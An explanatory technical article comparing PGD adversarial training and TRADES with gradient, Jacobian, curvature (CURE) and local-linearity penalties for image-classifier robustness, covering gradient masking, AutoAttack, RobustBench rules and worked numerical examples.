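# Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties compared with PGD adversarial training: robust accuracy and compute cost

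## What is being compared, and how is robust accuracy measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Ordinary training gives no protection against this. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a conventionally trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

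Researchers train networks to resist attacks in two main ways. In PGD adversarial training and its relative TRADES, they attack the training images and train the network to classify the results. With a sensitivity regularizer, they leave the images alone and add a penalty on how sharply the network's loss or outputs respond to small changes in the input. Both approaches require extra computation and usually reduce clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack, is much harder to measure than clean accuracy or computing time, and published figures have been wrong by enough to reverse the ranking of methods.

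### The threat model

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) assumes a white-box attacker, who has the complete network, including its weights. The attacker may add any perturbation δ to an image x as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The paper sets ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels, which is small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

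An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no allowed δ leads to a wrong answer. Nobody can check this exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer, so evaluators run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a better attack might also succeed on the images that survived. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the bound is loose if the attack is weak.

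### Training on attacked images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker into the training objective. With θ for the network's weights, L for the loss on an image x with label y, and E for the average over the data, they minimize

min_θ E( max_{‖δ‖∞≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. They approximate the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

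xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. PGD-k means k such steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the allowed region and took seven steps of two pixel levels each, with ε set to eight levels. They then updated the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training.

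PGD adversarial training works only if PGD comes close to the true inner maximum and the gradient at the attacked image is a useful direction for updating the weights. The loss has many separate peaks, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the peaks it reached had nearly the same height. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient is useful when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Networks trained at large ε with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that needs less compute, overfitted to the narrow range of images it produces and had no robustness to PGD.

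TRADES starts from a different account of the error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Their toy example has a single input between 0 and 1 and a label that flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no natural errors, yet an attacker can overturn every answer it gives. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and an attacker cannot make it worse. TRADES lets the user choose a point between such extremes:

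min_θ E( L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′−x‖∞≤ε} D(f(x), f(x′)) )

f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, and D measures how far the prediction on the attacked image x′ diverges from the prediction on the clean one. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. The inner search again uses PGD, but now to increase D. The search has to start from a slightly displaced copy of x because D has zero gradient at x itself.

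The weight β affects both clean and robust accuracy considerably, so the two should be reported together. Using CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.031, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and measured its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%.

### Penalizing sensitivity instead

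A sensitivity regularizer adds a penalty to the training loss without running a full attack on each image. A gradient penalty measures the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the pixels, and a Jacobian penalty does the same for the derivatives of all the outputs. Curvature penalties measure how fast the gradient changes near the image, and local linearity penalties measure the error of a straight-line prediction of the loss. Training a network to reduce its gradient requires differentiating through that gradient, which is called double backpropagation. For a plain gradient penalty, this takes a small, fixed number of passes through the network, whereas the compute for PGD adversarial training grows with every attack step. Zhang and colleagues distinguish TRADES from earlier gradient regularization because its added term compares the outputs at two separate points, up to ε apart.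 A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, so a gradient penalty protects against an attack of size ε only if the loss stays flat that far from the image.

### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD use the network's gradient to find adversarial examples, and a gradient penalty changes that same gradient. A network trained with the penalty may therefore resist PGD because its predictions are stable, or because its gradients no longer lead PGD to the adversarial examples that exist. Serban (2020) raises the second problem, known as gradient masking, in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* for defenses that minimize gradients during learning.

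The term "gradient masking" goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which described attacks on a network that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker trains a substitute network, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target. These transferred examples defeated a defense that used perturbations of size 0.15 at rates of up to 71.25%, but a defense that used size 0.3 resisted them. The paper concluded that robustness only to very small perturbations is a form of gradient masking. This is directly relevant to penalties computed at the training image itself.

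Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, defines masking more broadly as any defense that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms, whether because it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way. He also shows that a network can have a small gradient and still be easy to fool. His example puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit. The gradient becomes zero almost everywhere because each stair is flat, but the network loses only some precision in its input and is about as easy to fool as before.

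*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One attack technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defended network unchanged but replaces the component that masks the gradients with a smooth approximation when computing them. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking, and its robust accuracy stayed at 47%.

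They also list symptoms that an evaluator can check:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search found none;
- a larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate;
- an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.

In each case, either an attacker with less information or effort does better than one with more, or giving the attacker more freedom doesn't help, so the gradient search must have gone wrong.

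### Why a fixed PGD test can overstate robustness

Even without masking, measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Adding more steps to the same attack soon makes little difference. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their larger TRADES network, its robust accuracy was 56.61% with 20 steps and 56.43% with 1,000. A more varied set of attacks later reduced the same network's accuracy to 53.08%.

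That set is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual choice of loss, cross-entropy. A fixed step is too coarse late in the search or too timid early on, and the user has to guess a good value for every new network. Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step as it goes. It begins with steps of 2ε and adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one. At set checkpoints (with 100 iterations, after 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on) it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

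1. Fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the smaller later steps refine the best candidate.

### Why the choice of loss matters

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit z, and the highest logit decides the answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p. The gradient of cross-entropy for an image of true class y is

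∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

If the network is nearly certain, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole expression vanishes. Multiplying all logits by a large positive constant can make a network this certain without changing any of its decisions, so it remains exactly as vulnerable. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1 and the first is correct, p_y is about 0.84 and the gradient is usable. If the logits are multiplied by 100, the probability of the other classes drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so PGD on cross-entropy has no direction to follow.

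Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. With z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ for the three highest logits,

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. A factor common to all the logits cancels, so the example above gives −2/3 before and after the multiplication. The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses the same difference without the denominator, so extreme scaling can still distort it.

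A network from Atzmon and colleagues' *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) shows the effect. Its cross-entropy gradients were zero at almost every pixel, and Croce and Hein made PGD far more effective by dividing the logits by a constant. Across 43 networks, changing the loss lowered measured robust accuracy more than adapting the step size did. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%.

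### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it to a particular defense:

1. **APGD on cross-entropy.** One run of 100 iterations, aiming at any wrong class.
2. **Targeted APGD on the DLR loss.** Nine runs of 100 iterations, each pushing the image towards one chosen wrong class. The targets are the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. The targeted loss compares z_y with the target's logit and has a slightly different denominator, z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2.
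3. **Targeted FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target by a flat surface and moves towards it. AutoAttack again uses nine targets and 100 iterations each.
4. **Square Attack.** Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use no gradients. Their attack changes square patches at random positions and reads only the network's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

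An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so each attack runs only on images on which all the earlier ones failed. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, in percent. The last row is for a network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the k largest activations in each layer. The attacks used ε = 8/255 on the network trained with PGD adversarial training and ε = 0.031 on the other three.

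| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

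For the two adversarially trained networks, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy. Square Attack is weaker, as expected, because it doesn't use gradients. On the level-set network, the cross-entropy attack alone would have given a robust accuracy almost twice the real one. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack did best. A gradient-free attack beating gradient-based ones is one symptom of gradient masking. The combined robust accuracy for this network is also lower than under any single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

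Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. Several defenses that had claimed the best robustness at the time had lower robust accuracy than plain PGD adversarial training.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and admits only networks on which that test tends to be reliable. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

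- The network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, which excludes tricks like Goodfellow's staircase.
- Its output must involve no randomness.
- It must not run an optimization loop while classifying.

Defenses that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A submission also needs a public paper and the trained weights, and the organizers repeat the evaluation. They temporarily accept entries without weights but mark them as unverified. The conditions don't restrict the training method, and a gradient penalty makes gradients small, not zero, so networks trained with sensitivity regularizers can enter.

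A fixed test encourages defenses that happen to suit it, so the organizers also accept adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one defense. The leaderboard shows the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack reduces robust accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one cut the network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

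Adaptive attacks have also lowered the measured robust accuracy of much stronger entries. On the April 2026 leaderboard, a network with an added MeanSparse component scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under APGD with BPDA, and the drop moved it out of first place. Another entry, which attaches a neural differential equation to an adversarially trained network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators crafted the attacks on the underlying network and transferred them to the full model.

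### What makes a comparison fair

A common attack removes one source of error. Others remain, and some are as large as the differences between training methods.

Network size affects robust accuracy. RobustBench lists four networks from Rebuffi and colleagues' *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), each trained with an additional million synthetic images. Their AutoAttack scores range from 56.66% for a small PreActResNet-18 to 64.64% for a very large WideResNet-106-16. Training data can matter just as much. Gowal and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two entries with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture, at 65.88% with extra data and 57.20% without. In these examples, using the small network lowers accuracy by about eight points, and leaving out the extra data lowers it by about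 nine. A penalty tested on a small network with only the standard training set has both disadvantages, so comparing its score with 64.64% or 65.88% would be a poor test of the penalty itself.

The activation function, the non-linear operation inside each layer, needs the same control. The usual choice, ReLU, passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope jumps at zero and is constant everywhere else, so double backpropagation gets little information from differentiating that slope. A smooth function can therefore help a gradient penalty more than it helps adversarial training, and a study that changes the activation for only one of the two methods can't separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the method.

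Several CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES, use a perturbation size of ε = 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of the standard 8/255. This makes the attack slightly weaker, but the difference is far too small to explain a gap of several points in robust accuracy.

Finally, models should be compared on the same test images, and on enough of them. According to the software documentation by Croce and colleagues, RobustBench uses 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein had earlier used 1,000 for ImageNet and measured 27.6% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues, which is listed at 29.22% on RobustBench. Chance alone could produce most of that difference, because an accuracy near 28% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points when measured on 1,000 images. With 10,000 images, the standard error is at most 0.5 points.

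## How do the gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties work?

PGD adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of each training image. Sensitivity regularizers replace most or all of that search with an estimate based on derivatives. The estimate comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there plus corrections. With L(x) for the loss at image x, holding the weights and the label fixed,

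L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g = ∇ₓL(x) is the input gradient, with one entry per pixel value. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss.

### The first-order worst case

Suppose the loss were exactly linear around x, so that the curvature term vanished. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε then wants the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ to be as large as possible. The pixels don't interact, so the best choice is δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Each pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, which gives

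max_{‖δ‖∞≤ε} gᵀδ = ε Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

To first order, the worst-case increase in the loss is therefore ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, and the perturbation that reaches it, ε·sign(g), is the one-step FGSM attack. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derived a family of penalties from this argument. The penalty uses the L1 norm of the gradient when the attacker's change to each pixel is limited, and the gradient's Euclidean norm when the Euclidean length of δ is limited.

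The L1 norm also depends on image size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures with untrained weights, this norm grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so at equal ε an untrained network has about seven times the first-order vulnerability on ImageNet. In the paper's experiments, this dependence remained after both ordinary and PGD training but weakened as regularization became stronger.

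### A worked example

A logistic classifier with two inputs can show what the first-order estimate leaves out. Its weights are w = (2, −1) and its loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the classifier's score, signed so that m is positive when the answer is correct. For a point with margin 1, the clean loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313.

The attacker lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε. No other allowed change reduces it more, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−(1−3ε)). The gradient at the clean point is −0.269 · (2, −1), which has an L1 norm of 0.807, so the first-order estimate is 0.313 + 0.807ε. The Hessian term adds 0.885ε².

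| ε | First-order estimate | With the curvature term | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| 0.3 | 0.555 | 0.635 | 0.644 |

Tripling ε raises the first-order error almost tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.089, and most of that error comes from curvature. The gradient still gives the right direction of attack here. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows that for logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. On a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the score itself is nonlinear in the input, so the attack direction and the size of the estimate can both be wrong.

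The estimate fails badly if the weights and bias in the example are multiplied by 10. The margin becomes 10, but every decision stays the same, and the attacker still needs ε just above 1/3 to change the answer. The L1 norm of the gradient, however, drops from 0.807 to 0.0014. At ε = 0.3 the first-order estimate of the loss is 0.0005, and adding the curvature term raises it only to 0.002, while the true worst-case loss is 0.313. The model is now nearly certain of its answer on the clean image, and the same near-certainty leaves PGD on cross-entropy without a useful gradient. A penalty on derivatives at the clean image would fall even though the model is no more robust.

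### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on

min_θ E( L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They credit the idea to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. A training step with double backpropagation goes as follows:

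1. Run the image forward through the network and compute L.
2. Run backward from L to the pixels to get g, and keep a record of the operations involved.
3. Add λ‖g‖₂² to L.
4. Run backward from this total to the weights, passing through the operations recorded in step 2.

Unlike ordinary training, the last step needs mixed derivatives, which measure how the input gradient changes with each weight.

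A per-pixel limit calls for the L1 norm, yet this penalty squares the Euclidean norm. Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, show how a square can arise. In their derivation the attacker may move any distance but pays a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2s), so larger perturbations cost more. If the loss is twice differentiable, its curvature never exceeds C, and s is below 1/C, the attacker gains at most

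½ · s/(1 − sC) · ‖g‖²

with the norm again chosen to match the way one measures the attack. A hard limit on the perturbation thus leads to a penalty on the norm itself, and a gradually rising cost leads to a penalty on its square. The square puts more pressure on images with large gradients and little on those whose gradients are already small.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, went back to the unsquared L1 norm for ImageNet. Their loss is

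0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The division by σ is there because the pixel values are themselves divided by σ before they enter the network. With both weights equal to 1, this would be exactly the first-order worst-case loss. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start of training, and the authors needed an optimizer with adaptive step sizes and a warm-up learning rate of only 10⁻⁵ to keep accuracy from collapsing.

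Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by using finite differences. They evaluate the loss at x and at a second point a distance h away in a direction d of length one, and penalize the squared slope between the two:

( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

For Euclidean attacks, d is g divided by its length. For per-pixel attacks, d is sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values, and the slope then approximates ‖g‖₁/√N. The constant √N makes no difference because rescaling λ can cancel it. Each training step computes g, forms d, and then treats d as a fixed vector. An ordinary backward pass through the two loss values gives the weight update.

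The finite step also makes the penalty sensitive to curvature, because the slope between two points depends on how the loss bends between them. The penalty is zero only if the loss at distance h from x equals the loss at x. In the rescaled logistic example, a step that moves each input by 0.3 raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.313, so the finite-difference penalty is large even though the exact gradient penalty is almost zero.

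Finlay and Oberman measured this effect on CIFAR-10 networks. They took the loss to be the difference between the highest wrong output and the correct one, and estimated the largest gap between this loss and its linear prediction within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The gap was 1.80 for an undefended network, 1.31 with the double-backpropagation penalty, and 0.02 with the finite-difference penalty at the same λ. It was also 0.02 with PGD adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The average gradient norm followed the same pattern, at 3.05, 2.75 and 0.35 for the first three networks. Much of the finite-difference penalty's benefit therefore seems to come from the finite step.

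The best value of h in their CIFAR-10 experiments against per-pixel attacks was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of this length changes each of the 3,072 input values by about 0.5/255, far less than the 8/255 the attacker is allowed.

### The Jacobian penalty

The rescaled classifier has a small input gradient because the gradient of cross-entropy is a product:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

J is the Jacobian of the logits, with one row of pixel derivatives for each class. The vector p holds the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Near-certainty in the correct class shrinks p − y but not J, so a model cannot reduce a penalty on J just by becoming more confident. Multiplying the weights of the logistic classifier by 10 makes its Jacobian ten times larger, so the penalty rises.

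Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalize the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They justify it by the distance to the nearest decision boundary. To first order, the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary between the correct class y and another class k is

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₂

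The denominator is the length of the difference between two rows of J, which cannot exceed √2‖J‖_F. The smallest perturbation d* that changes the answer therefore satisfies, to first order,

d* ≥ min_{k≠y} (z_y − z_k) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

Cross-entropy training increases the numerator and the penalty decreases the denominator. Both are needed, because dividing all the logits by 10 would shrink J tenfold without moving any decision boundary. The bound uses only the Jacobian at x, but the change in the logits under attack depends on the Jacobian along the whole path from x to the perturbed input. The bound is also in Euclidean distance, so it doesn't give a tight limit on the change to each pixel.

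Jakubovitz and Giryes first train the network normally, then continue training with the penalty. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this gave slightly higher clean accuracy than using the penalty from the start (98.44% against 98.35%) and slightly larger distances to the nearest adversarial example. Penalizing the Jacobian of an earlier layer generally gave less robustness than penalizing the Jacobian of the logits.

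Computing ‖J‖_F exactly takes a separate backward pass for every class, which means ten on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from random projections instead, an approach that *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already tried for improving clean accuracy. For C classes and a random vector v of length one,

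‖J‖_F² = C · E( ‖vᵀJ‖₂² )

On average, a random direction gives each output 1/C of its squared length, and the cross terms between different outputs cancel. Multiplying by C recovers the full sum. The training step is:

1. Draw C normally distributed numbers for each image and scale them to a vector v of length one.
2. Compute the single number vᵀz from the logits z.
3. Run backward from vᵀz to the pixels, which gives vᵀJ.
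4. Add (λ/2) · C · ‖vᵀJ‖₂² to the loss, averaged over the batch, and run backward to the weights.

One projection gives a noisy estimate of ‖J‖_F² for a single image. If a two-class network has a Jacobian with rows (2, −1) and (0, 0), ‖J‖_F² is 5, but the estimate can be anything from 0 to 10 depending on v. But the errors are nearly independent across images, so they largely cancel within a batch. Hoffman and colleagues expect the remaining error to shrink as 1/√(batch size × number of projections). For a small MNIST network and batches of 100 images, a single projection gave almost the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

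The random vector can also be on the input side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) draws a normally distributed direction u in pixel space and averages ‖Ju‖₂², which has the same expected value, ‖J‖_F². Computing Ju takes only a forward pass, because software can carry u through the network together with the image. Choosing directions in pixel space also makes it possible to exclude some, such as the direction of x itself.

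### CURE: penalizing curvature

A small gradient or Jacobian at x is a poor guide to the loss farther away if the loss surface curves sharply. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training reduces this curvature. They fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images before and after. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature along one direction in pixel space, and fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller. To test whether lower curvature itself causes robustness, they designed CURE (curvature regularization), a penalty that reduces curvature without training on adversarial examples.

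Their theoretical argument concerns a classifier with two classes. Let t be the loss at which the answer flips (log 2 for the logistic loss), and let c = t − L(x) be the distance left to that threshold. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H and u the corresponding direction, of length one. The smallest fooling perturbation r* then satisfies

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

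All norms are Euclidean. The lower bound assumes that the steepest slope and the greatest curvature lie in the same direction, so a perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa². Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives the formula. The upper bound comes from an attacker who moves along u. Both bounds shrink as ν grows, so with the gradient held fixed, a more curved loss is easier to attack. The two bounds are equal if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

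The theorem assumes that the classifier gets x right, that ν is not negative, and that the quadratic approximation describes the loss all the way to the threshold. The last assumption is the weakest. In the original logistic example, the gradient and u are parallel, so both bounds give 0.459, while the true distance is 1/√5, or about 0.447. The formula is much closer than the slope alone, which would give 0.632, but its "lower bound" is above the true distance, so it cannot certify that a network is safe. Converting a Euclidean bound to a per-pixel limit also weakens it, by a factor of up to √3,072, or about 55, on CIFAR-10.

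To lower the curvature in every direction, one would penalize the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over normally distributed random vectors z, and a difference of gradients approximates each product without computing the full Hessian:

Hz ≈ (∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)) / h

Averaging over many random directions would still be expensive, and most directions have little curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction, the sign of the gradient. They had found that the gradient tends to line up with the direction of greatest curvature. The normalized inner product between the two averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, while two random directions would give about 0.02. The CURE objective is

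L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

Each training step computes the gradient at x, takes its sign to get z, and computes a second gradient at x + hz. The weight update then reduces both the loss and the difference between the two gradients, which again requires differentiating through a gradient. Fine-tuning started from a conventionally trained network and ran for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), with h rising from 0 to 1.5 over the first five.

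The step h must not be too small. The slope of ReLU changes only in jumps, so the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere. A finite step crosses some of the jumps, so the resulting change in gradient can be measured. A finite step also reveals the change in the rescaled logistic classifier's gradient. When a step moves each input by 0.3, the difference between the gradients before and after the step has length 0.46 for the original classifier and 6.0 for the rescaled one.

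The point x + hz lies in the same direction from x as an FGSM example. FGSM training lowers the loss at that point, which a network can do even if its loss surface is jagged everywhere else, whereas CURE trains the gradient there to match the gradient at x. CURE controls curvature along only one direction per image, so the surface could still bend in others. On CIFAR-10, however, an estimate of total curvature from 100 random directions also fell during training.

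CURE does not directly penalize the size of the gradient. A smaller gradient improves the bounds, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that forcing the gradient to shrink risks gradient masking.

### LLR: penalizing the error of the linear prediction

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure departures from linearity over the whole region open to the attacker. Their quantity γ is the largest error of the linear prediction:

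γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖∞≤ε} |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀg|

They first tracked γ during PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10. γ was around 10 with one or two attack steps and fell to around 0.1 with four or more. The networks trained with one or two steps had no robustness to a strong attack, because their loss surfaces had become so irregular that a short gradient search could not find the adversarial examples. They reasoned that penalizing γ directly should prevent this even when the search during training is short.

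The bound behind their local linearity regularizer, LLR, holds for every allowed δ:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀg| + γ(ε, x)

The proof adds and subtracts δᵀg on the left and applies the triangle inequality. It only requires the loss to be differentiable once. The bound holds for any number of classes, applies directly to a per-pixel limit, and uses no quadratic approximation. In the logistic example with ε = 0.3, the slope term is at most 0.242 and γ is 0.089, which add up to the true rise in the loss, 0.331. In the rescaled version, γ is 0.313, almost the entire rise, although the gradient and the Hessian at the clean point are both close to zero.

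The bound requires the exact maximum in γ. For a deep network, training can only approximate that maximum by search, and a search that misses it underestimates γ. The bound is still a good reason to use the penalty, but the values computed during training don't guarantee robustness.

The training objective penalizes both terms of the bound:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀg|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong. A training step has three parts:

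1. Start from a random δ within the allowed region.
2. Take a few projected gradient steps that increase the error of the linear prediction.
3. Evaluate the objective at the δ this produces, and update the weights.

Qin and colleagues increased ε gradually from zero over the first 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 20 on ImageNet. They also replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, because the argument assumes a smooth loss.

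The slope term may look indispensable, since a steep but perfectly straight loss has γ = 0. With cross-entropy, however, a network can hardly have such a loss. The slope and the curvature both depend on the same Jacobian, and Qin and colleagues derive

|δᵀg| ≤ √( (2/p_y) · (γ(ε, x) + |e|) )

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a particular quadratic approximation to the loss. If the network classifies the image with reasonable confidence and e is small, a small γ forces the slope term to be small too. Keeping the slope term still improved robust accuracy in their experiments, mostly on ImageNet.

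LLR lies between a pure penalty and adversarial training. The input-gradient, Jacobian and CURE penalties are computed by a fixed procedure at or near the clean image, while LLR runs an inner maximization over the same region as PGD. Like TRADES, it compares two points up to ε apart, but it searches for the loss's largest departure from linearity instead of the largest change in the prediction. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Qin and colleagues used only two steps for this search, compared with 30 for their adversarially trained baseline. On CIFAR-10 they used 10 or 15, depending on the network, which is more than the seven in the original version of PGD adversarial training. The later methods GradAlign and ELLE apply related linearity penalties within single-step adversarial training.

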